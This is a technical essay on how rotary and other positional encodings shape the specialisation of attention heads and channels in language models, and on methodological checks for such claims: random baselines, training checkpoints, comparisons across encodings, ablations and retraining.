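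Llama 3 has the same rotary base as OLMo 2, and when Oka and colleagues stopped the same range of channels from rotating in Llama 3, perplexity did not change. Together, the results suggest that these channels are used to match content. But the results come from different models and measures, and perplexity is a poor guide to retrieval. Applying both interventions to the same retrieval heads, with the same passphrase test, would give a much clearer answer. If the channels matter only for content, recall should stay near 1.00 when they stop rotating.

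Even then, the slow channels might not be matching the passphrase. In the apostrophe head, the slow band controls how much attention goes to the start marker by default. If retrieval heads use their slow channels the same way, zeroing them could change how attention is split between the start marker and the rest of the text, which would reduce recall even if other channels did the matching. One could check this by calculating how much higher the slow channels score the passphrase than other ordinary tokens.

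Separate evidence suggests that retrieval heads choose their targets mostly by content. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Full Attention Strikes Back*, trained small projections to imitate the attention of retrieval heads in Qwen3 models. The projections took each query and key before rotation, so they had no direct access to distance, and reduced it to 16 dimensions. They still found the relevant tokens with over 90% recall. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the slow channels, but the projections could use every channel, so the result doesn't show which channels do the matching.

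### Large values and knowledge from context

The high-norm bands have also led to a broader claim about the role of slow channels. In *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025) found that in many language models, unusually large values concentrate in certain dimensions of queries and keys, but not of value vectors. They report that these values matter much more for using information in the current text than for recalling facts stored in the model's weights.

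According to the summary in *massive activations in drope evidence for attention*, a follow-up on the forum LessWrong, the large values are concentrated in slow channels, and disrupting these values harms passkey retrieval, sentiment analysis and mathematical reasoning, but not factual recall.

This supports the claim that trained models use their slow channels for something important, and the contrast with factual recall makes general damage a less likely explanation. But it doesn't establish that the channels match content, because disrupting a large value changes everything the channel contributes, including any default attention to the start marker. Large values that are the same for every key also cancel in the softmax, so we can't tell from size alone which tokens a channel distinguishes.

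Jin and colleagues conclude that RoPE causes the concentration of large values, which appears from the first layers. Rotation within a layer cannot fully explain the pattern, since Oka and Hanafusa also found high-norm bands in the unrotated layers of Llama 4. The LessWrong follow-up made a more direct comparison using DroPE, a method that removes RoPE from a trained model and then briefly retrains it. Disrupting the large values destroyed passkey retrieval in the original RoPE model but did not affect it in the DroPE version.

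The follow-up suggests that the retrained model learned other ways to attend. This would make sense if rotation had confined content matching to a few slow channels, because without rotation every dimension can match content at any distance. The comparison also shows that retrieval does not inherently need large values in those few channels.

*Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embeddings* (2025) provides similar evidence from training. It introduces PoPE, an encoding that separates content from position so that a dimension can rotate quickly without disrupting its content. In a 124-million-parameter model trained on web text, standard RoPE produced high norms in only a few channels, while PoPE spread them over a wider range of frequencies. With PoPE, every layer except the first had high norms at the high-frequency end.

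Both models learned from the same kind of text, so the distances between words that depend on each other cannot alone explain the difference. The way RoPE combines content with position must also affect which channels a model uses. However, norms are an imperfect measure of use and may not be fully comparable between the two encodings.

### Why weak sensitivity is still sensitivity

Wu and colleagues object to dividing the frequencies into positional and semantic ones. They point out that a slow channel still changes the attention score as distance grows, though more gradually than a fast one, so it carries some positional information.

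However, the change may be too small to matter. Over a text of L tokens, distance can change a channel's contribution by at most ωL |q| |k| / √d, provided L is short enough that the channel turns only slightly. If the slowest channel of a Llama 3 head could contribute up to 10 nats, distance could change that contribution by at most 0.2 nats over 8,192 tokens, which would alter an attention weight by about 20%. For many purposes, such a channel can be treated as if it did not rotate.

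The reply fails for models with a smaller base. Gemma's channel 119 is among the slowest tenth, but its contribution changes by several nats with distance within the training length. Whether a slow channel is effectively unaffected by position therefore depends on its frequency, the length of the text and the size of its queries and keys, not on its rank among the channels.

Wu and colleagues also note that changing the length of the training texts changes which channels a model uses most. They take this as evidence against a fixed division between semantic and positional frequencies. But a model that matched content would shift in the same direction, because it has to match relevant words at the distances where they occur, and longer distances require slower channels.

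The two explanations differ in how slow the channels should be. Wu and colleagues' theory favours a channel that makes half a turn over the longest relevant distance, which would reverse an aligned match at that distance. To match content reliably, a channel would have to make much less than a quarter turn. In their experiment with blocks of numbers, a channel at the typical frequency made close to half a turn, which favours the positional explanation for that task. However, the numbers were noisy and the target was always 16 positions back, so matching content would have helped the model little.

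Low-frequency channels hardly matter in the fixed-lag heads that Cheng and colleagues studied, but they could still support a coarser use of position, such as the slight preference for recent tokens in one of Urrutia and colleagues' small models.

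## Testing a claim of specialisation against the built-in differences

A large norm in a slow channel could mean that the channel matches content, that it makes coarse use of position, or that it sends attention to the start marker by default. Other apparent signs of specialisation in a head or channel are similarly ambiguous. Each check below guards against a particular mistake. The checks are ordered from least to most demanding, starting with those that need only the model's code and weights and ending with retraining. Li's study of previous-token heads includes nearly all of them, so it is the main example.

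### State a claim that could fail

"Head 7 is local" is hard to refute, because almost every head attends to nearby tokens on some texts. A better claim specifies the behaviour, the texts and a threshold, such as "on random tokens, head 7 puts over half its attention weight on the previous token, and at least twice as much as an untrained head with the same slope". The claim must also be about something with a definite meaning, which under RoPE is a whole channel rather than one of its dimensions.

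Writing the claim down before testing it stops a researcher from fitting the interpretation to the result. Li predicted that induction heads in GPT-2 would have strongly directional query-key products. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it, which lets the model repeat the sequence. Heads with stronger induction behaviour instead had less directional products (rank correlation −0.50).

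Li had also recorded the alternative that a previous-token head in an earlier layer may already have written into each token what came before it, in which case the induction head only has to match content. To test this, Li ranked all earlier heads by how strongly their output feeds into an induction head's keys. For all three induction heads tested in GPT-2 and all three in Pythia-410m, the model's main previous-token head ranked first among 60 to 176 candidates.

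### Predict the pattern from the encoding alone

The next step is to calculate what attention pattern the encoding would produce if every key had the same content score. For an ALiBi head, the slope determines the whole pattern. For a RoPE channel, the frequency determines how sensitive it is to distance, but not which distance it prefers. Skipping this step leads people to attribute effects of the formula to training. For example, steep ALiBi heads can seem to have learned to link verbs to nearby arguments, when their slopes already favour nearby tokens.

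Li's measure concerns the matrix M = W_QᵀW_K, which gives the score of any two token vectors before the encoding acts. Applied to a vector, M can stretch it, turn it or do both. A direction that M only stretches has a real eigenvalue, equal to the stretching factor. Where M turns vectors, its eigenvalues come in complex pairs, and a larger turn (up to 90 degrees) makes their imaginary parts a larger share of their size. The measure adds up these parts over all eigenvalues λ:

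D = Σ |Im λ| / Σ |λ|.

If M rotates every vector in a plane by 45 degrees, D is 0.71, and if it rotates them by 90 degrees, D is 1. D is 0 when M is symmetric, which means that two tokens get the same score when they swap roles as query and key.

Neither ALiBi nor RoPE changes M directly, and standard initialisation draws M's weights the same way under both. The encoding alone should therefore not make D differ between models. Any difference must come from training, although the encoding may have influenced what the model learned.

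### Compare with random weights

Random matrices score about 0.6 on D, so a score of 0.6 is not evidence that a head has learned to rotate. The eigenvalues of a large random matrix are spread about equally over all directions in the complex plane, which would make D equal to 2/π, or 0.64. Li's random matrices for GPT-2 average 0.608. Each has the same singular values as a trained M, so it stretches vectors by the same amounts, but in random directions. The comparison therefore tests the directions learned in training, not the size of the weights.

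In the RoPE models, the strongest previous-token heads have a D of around 0.61, while the median over all heads is between 0.40 and 0.45. This gap arose because training made most other heads less rotational, while the previous-token heads stayed near the random baseline. Without that baseline, the gap would suggest that training had made the previous-token heads rotational. In Pythia-1.4B, even the previous-token heads became somewhat less rotational, with a median 3.7 standard deviations below the baseline, compared with 13.9 for the typical head.

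A random baseline has to keep the head's positional encoding. It should use random queries and keys with the original slope for an ALiBi head, or the original frequencies for a RoPE head. The size of the random weights also matters. In a RoPE head, small initial weights give nearly even attention, whereas random weights as large as the trained ones can produce sharp peaks by chance. If the only baseline has small weights, peaks that larger random weights could also produce may look like specialisation.

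Some locality appears without training or a positional encoding. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) reports that in randomly initialised models, tokens at nearby positions have similar vectors after the first attention layer. This happens because of the causal mask. If each token averages evenly over itself and all earlier tokens, the averages at positions 100 and 101 share 100 tokens. For independent value vectors, the correlation between these averages is √(100/101), or 0.995, while the correlation between positions 100 and 400 is only 0.5. A later head that matches similar vectors will favour nearby tokens without having learned anything about distance.

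The same applies to whole models. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) measured how strongly each input token influences the final position's output in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model. The earliest tokens and the last one had the most influence. Early tokens enter many of the averages that later layers combine, and the last token passes directly through the residual connections, which carry each token's vector from layer to layer. Removing RoPE hardly changed the ranking of positions by influence (a rank correlation of 0.99).

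Chowdhury then ran a trained copy on texts made of 300-token excerpts joined without separators. The U-shaped curve remained, but sharp spikes appeared at the boundaries between excerpts. The untrained model had no such spikes, so they are good evidence of learning, while the overall curve is not. Chowdhury also points out that influence of this kind is not the same as retrieval accuracy.

Even measures designed to detect meaning can fail this check. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) split the activations of Pythia models into features and automatically scored how well each feature could be explained. Models with random weights scored much closer to the trained ones than to a control expected to perform at chance.

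### Follow the part through training

A difference from random weights shows that training changed something, but not when, or whether the change was related to the behaviour. Saved checkpoints can show the order of events. Li examined 22 checkpoints each of Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m, from before the first training step to the end of training.

At step 0, the median D was 0.61, matching the random baseline. In both models, the head that became the main previous-token head gave the previous token 37% of its attention weight at step 512 and 95% at step 1,000. Between those steps, its rotary phase (the share of its rotary score that comes from the sine terms) rose from the 3rd or 4th percentile of the model's heads to between the 90th and the 99th. The median D of all heads fell later, ending at about 0.40 in one model and 0.45 in the other.

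So the mark appeared with the behaviour. Li had asked in advance whether the phase could identify the future previous-token head early, and it could not. The order between steps 512 and 1,000 is unknown because there was no checkpoint in that interval. The weights also changed less than the jump in percentile suggests. The phase share started at 0.500, the value for random weights, and had reached only 0.578 by the end of training. When most heads are close to 0.5, a small difference can move one head past nearly all the others.

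Correlations across checkpoints can also mean little, because any two quantities that drift during one training run will correlate. In 45 checkpoints of OLMo 2, Bayram found that the number of retrieval heads stayed near 100 for about two trillion tokens and then rose to between 300 and 449. The average size of the query weights fell as the number rose, with a correlation of −0.75. Both changed during the same run, so Bayram draws no conclusion about which caused the other. The finished model has only 87 retrieval heads in Bayram's main analysis. Later training may have removed the rest, but the count also depends on the length of the test texts and the detection threshold.

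### Compare models with other encodings

If an encoding causes a pattern, models with another encoding should lack the pattern or show it in a different form. Li took the five strongest previous-token heads in each of seven models and ranked each one's D against those of all the heads in the same model. Three of the models use learned absolute positions, an older method that adds a trained vector for each position to the token vectors.

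| Model | Encoding | Median percentile of D |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | Learned absolute | 14 |
| GPT-2 small | Learned absolute | 21 |
| OPT-1.3B | Learned absolute | 23 |
| BLOOM-1b1 | ALiBi | 26 |
| Llama 3 8B | RoPE | 79 |
| Pythia-1.4B | RoPE on a quarter of the dimensions | 85 |
| Pythia-410m | RoPE on a quarter of the dimensions | 89 |

Heads with the same function therefore have different kinds of weights under different encodings. Li's explanation is that a model with absolute positions can find the previous token by matching the vectors of neighbouring positions. This needs no rotation, and neither does ALiBi's penalty. Head size does not explain the difference, since GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and Pythia-410m all have 64-dimensional heads.

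The p-value for this result is 0.029. There are 35 ways to assign the label "RoPE" to three of the seven models, and only one of them picks the three with the highest medians. If the labels were unrelated to D, that would happen one time in 35. This is the smallest p-value the test can give with these seven models.

Treating the individual heads as independent gives a p-value of 0.000025, but heads in one model share its training data, its layers and the random variation of its training run. A thousand more heads from Llama 3 would not show whether another RoPE model behaves the same way. Li therefore counts each model as one observation. This may still overstate the evidence, because the two Pythia models come from one family. Counting them as one leaves six families, two of which use RoPE, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/15, or 0.067.

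Bayram's results for Llama 2 show how much the choice of unit can matter. Retrieval heads appeared to have larger query weights than other heads, with a p-value of 0.000007 in a test that treated all 1,024 heads as independent. Shuffling the label "retrieval head" only among heads in the same layer raised the p-value to 0.43. Most of the apparent difference may reflect which layers contain the retrieval heads.

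The evidence about ALiBi is much weaker than the overall p-value suggests, because BLOOM is the only ALiBi model. BLOOM would rank below all three RoPE models by chance one time in four. Its low percentile could also come from its training data or some other feature of its design.

The choice of statistic also matters. Li calculated how well D predicts previous-token attention across all the heads of a model, after allowing for a simpler measure of asymmetry. This correlation did not separate the encodings, since it was positive in BLOOM, in two of the models with absolute positions and in all three RoPE models. A p-value of 0.029 is valid only if the comparison of top heads was planned in advance. The encodings do still separate when the comparison uses the top one, three or ten heads instead of five.

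### Intervene on the trained model

A learned pattern can be characteristic of an encoding without affecting what the model does. To test whether the rotary phase matters, Li removed it from one head at a time. Each channel contributes A cos(ωr) + B sin(ωr) to the score, and Li deleted the sine term, so a key one token before the query gets the same score as a key one token after it.

Li measured the loss on repeated random sequences, which a model can predict only by looking back at the first copy. The head whose phase mattered most was the strongest previous-token head in both Pythia models and the second strongest in Llama 3.

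| Model | Loss before | Loss after | Rank of the head by previous-token attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m | 0.52 | 2.24 | 1 of 384 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.56 | 1.11 | 1 of 384 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.30 | 0.91 | 2 of 1,024 |

If the most important head in each model were picked at random, a match this good in all three models would happen about once in 75 million times. Between 92 and 99% of heads changed the loss by less than 0.01. But most of the other strong previous-token heads also had almost no effect, possibly because several heads do the same job, so a strong previous-token pattern in a head's weights is not enough to show that the head matters to the model's loss.

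Applying the same intervention to every other head rules out the possibility that intervening on any head would cause the same damage, but not that any equally large change to this head would. Deleting an equally large part of this head's cosine terms would test the second possibility. In general, a control should match the intervention in the number of heads, their layers and the amount removed, and under RoPE it should remove whole channels.

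Li used a matched random control to test a related statistical claim, that D reflects the rotary phase. Allowing for the phase removed 61% of the remaining link between D and previous-token attention in Pythia-410m, and 38% in Pythia-1.4B. When Li assigned the rotated dimensions to channels at random, the same procedure still removed 31 to 38% on average, so much of the reduction came from knowing which dimensions rotate at all. The true assignment did clearly better than random ones only in the smaller model (p = 0.039, against 0.12 in the larger).

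A null result also needs checking. Bayram removed slow dimensions from OLMo 2's 30 strongest retrieval heads, one head at a time, and recall stayed perfect every time. The dimensions were shown to matter only when they were removed from all 30 heads at once. When a model performs a task perfectly and has many heads for it, a single-head intervention can miss a part that the model uses.

### Change the design and retrain

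Only retraining can test whether a model would have learned the same ability without the part. Li trained models with two attention layers of four heads each, using either learned absolute positions or RoPE. Every training sequence had its own random rule for which token follows which, and 10% of the tokens were noise. To predict the next token, a model had to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and use the token that followed it.

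Some versions added a penalty that forced M to be symmetric, and another forced the rotary phase to zero. The constraints differ because every sine term vanishes at distance 0, so M contains only the cosine coefficients and making it symmetric leaves the sine terms free. The table gives the number of steps before the ability formed, averaged over five seeds.

| Version | Steps | Compared with no constraint |
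|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute, no constraint | 600 | |
| Learned absolute, symmetric M | 1,740 | 2.9 times |
| RoPE, no constraint | 940 | |
| RoPE, symmetric M | about 1,560 | 1.7 times |
| RoPE, no phase | about 1,320 | 1.4 times |

Every version ended with the same ability, and suppressing the phase did less harm than Li had predicted. Removing the phase from a trained head had quadrupled Pythia-410m's loss, but models trained without it only took longer to learn. The damage from an ablation is therefore a poor guide to whether a part is necessary.

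The RoPE models without phase still formed a head that attends to the previous token. Cosines alone give the same score one token before and one token after the query, but the causal mask hides later tokens. Two channels with frequencies of 1 and 0.56 can then favour the previous token. For example, at distance r, the score 2.6 cos(0.56r) − cos(r) is 1.60 for r = 0, 1.66 for r = 1 and 1.55 for r = 2, so distance 1 scores higher than its neighbours. Other channels would have to suppress the peaks farther back.

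The RoPE models with a symmetric M have a D close to zero, yet their previous-token heads depend on distance in the same way as those of unconstrained models, because the sine terms produce this dependence. RoPE therefore does not require the high D of such heads in Pythia and Llama. Li calls the high D a fingerprint and not a blueprint because it is a common result of training with RoPE.

These small models do not reproduce everything in the large ones. With learned absolute positions, the solution they learn fastest is antisymmetric, whereas the strongest previous-token heads in GPT-2, OPT and GPT-Neo have mostly symmetric products. Li suggests that the difference arises because the large models were trained for much longer. None of the small models used ALiBi, so the retraining does not strengthen the evidence from BLOOM.

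### Letting heads learn their own frequencies

Retraining can also remove the built-in part. A head that barely uses most of RoPE's shared frequencies may not need them, or may need frequencies that RoPE doesn't include. *AdaRoPE* lets each head learn its own frequencies, along with a temperature that can sharpen its attention as the text gets longer. The models started from the standard frequencies and trained on 100 billion tokens of educational web text.

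On average, heads in deeper layers learned slower frequencies. The frequencies in use varied more from head to head than under standard RoPE, and the heads used their channels more evenly. In the paper's two examples, a head that relied on fast channels learned faster frequencies for them, and one that relied on slow channels learned slower frequencies. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.935 between each head's average frequency and the average weighted by usage. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because both are averages of the same learned frequencies.

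Prediction improved only slightly. The next table gives the final training loss in nats per token. Partial RoPE, the *p*-RoPE method of Barbero and colleagues, stops rotating the slowest channels but uses the same fixed list of frequencies for every head.

| Model | RoPE | Partial RoPE | AdaRoPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA design, 430 million parameters | 2.692 | 2.686 | 2.663 |
| Qwen3 design, 430 million | 2.671 | 2.659 | 2.656 |
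| LLaMA design, 1.3 billion | 2.452 | 2.444 | 2.442 |
| OLMoE design, 2.7 billion | 2.725 | 2.718 | 2.717 |

Partial RoPE, which does not give heads separate frequencies, achieved at least 80% of AdaRoPE's reduction in loss in three of the four models. But AdaRoPE raised mean accuracy on seven benchmarks by 0.9 points over standard RoPE, while partial RoPE raised it by less than 0.1.

Separate frequencies also do not explain the whole gain in the first model. The loss rose from 2.663 to 2.685 when all heads had to share one learned list of frequencies, and to 2.683 when the heads kept separate frequencies but lost the learned temperatures. Separate frequencies without the temperatures thus account for only 0.009 of the 0.029 nats gained over standard RoPE.

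*LeRoPE* found no benefit from giving each layer and head its own frequencies. In a model with 217 million parameters, one learned list shared by all heads lowered the loss by an average of 0.0066 nats over three seeds, with an improvement in every seed. Separate lists gave a loss 0.0018 nats higher than the shared list, a difference within the variation between seeds. Frequencies that stayed fixed during training gave most of the same gain. A new model trained with a frozen copy of the learned frequencies kept 64% of the improvement, and standard RoPE with a base of 500,000 achieved about 60% of it.

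The shared list changed which channels specialised. Training almost stopped the rotation of the slowest channels, and a single channel came to dominate the positional part of the score. In six runs with different model sizes and training lengths, this channel turned between 2.7 and 3.1 radians over the training length, close to the half turn that Wu and colleagues' rule predicts if tokens matter across the whole text. In one model, removing this channel raised the loss by 0.76 nats, while removing any other raised it by at most 0.07. Standard RoPE models of the same size had no dominant channel and spread their positional contributions over several.

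The fixed list of frequencies therefore constrains how a model uses its different channels, but it makes predictions only slightly worse within the training length. It is still uncertain whether heads need separate lists, because the two studies used different data and model sizes, and only *AdaRoPE* also learned temperatures.

The case for separate frequencies is stronger on longer texts. *AdaRoPE* extended Llama 3 8B from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens by adjusting the frequencies and temperatures on 100 texts, with all other weights frozen. On RULER, a set of long-context tests, the model scored 51.9 at the full length, compared with 12.8 for YaRN, a common method that rescales all heads identically. In the smaller SmolLM2, forcing heads to share the learned frequencies lowered the score from 15.8 to 10.7. A frozen head cannot adapt its queries and keys to a new rotation speed, so a change that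 suits a retrieval head may disrupt a previous-token head. A shared list of frequencies therefore limits a model that has already specialised, but these results do not show that it limited the heads when they first learned.

### The strongest claim each kind of evidence supports

The claims in this table assume a result in favour of specialisation and a suitable control.

| Evidence | Strongest claim it supports |
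|---|---|
| Attention map | On these texts, the head attends in this pattern. |
| Norm profile | The head's queries and keys are large in these channels, so the channels could have a large effect on its scores. |
| Random baseline that keeps the encoding | Training contributed to the pattern, because the encoding and random weights do not produce it. |
| Checkpoints | The pattern appeared at this stage of training, before, with or after the behaviour. |
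| Models with other encodings | Among models like these, the pattern goes with the encoding. |
| Ablation with matched controls | This trained model relies on the part for this task. |
| Retraining with one change to the design | The change causes models of this size to learn differently, and the ability does or does not require the part. |
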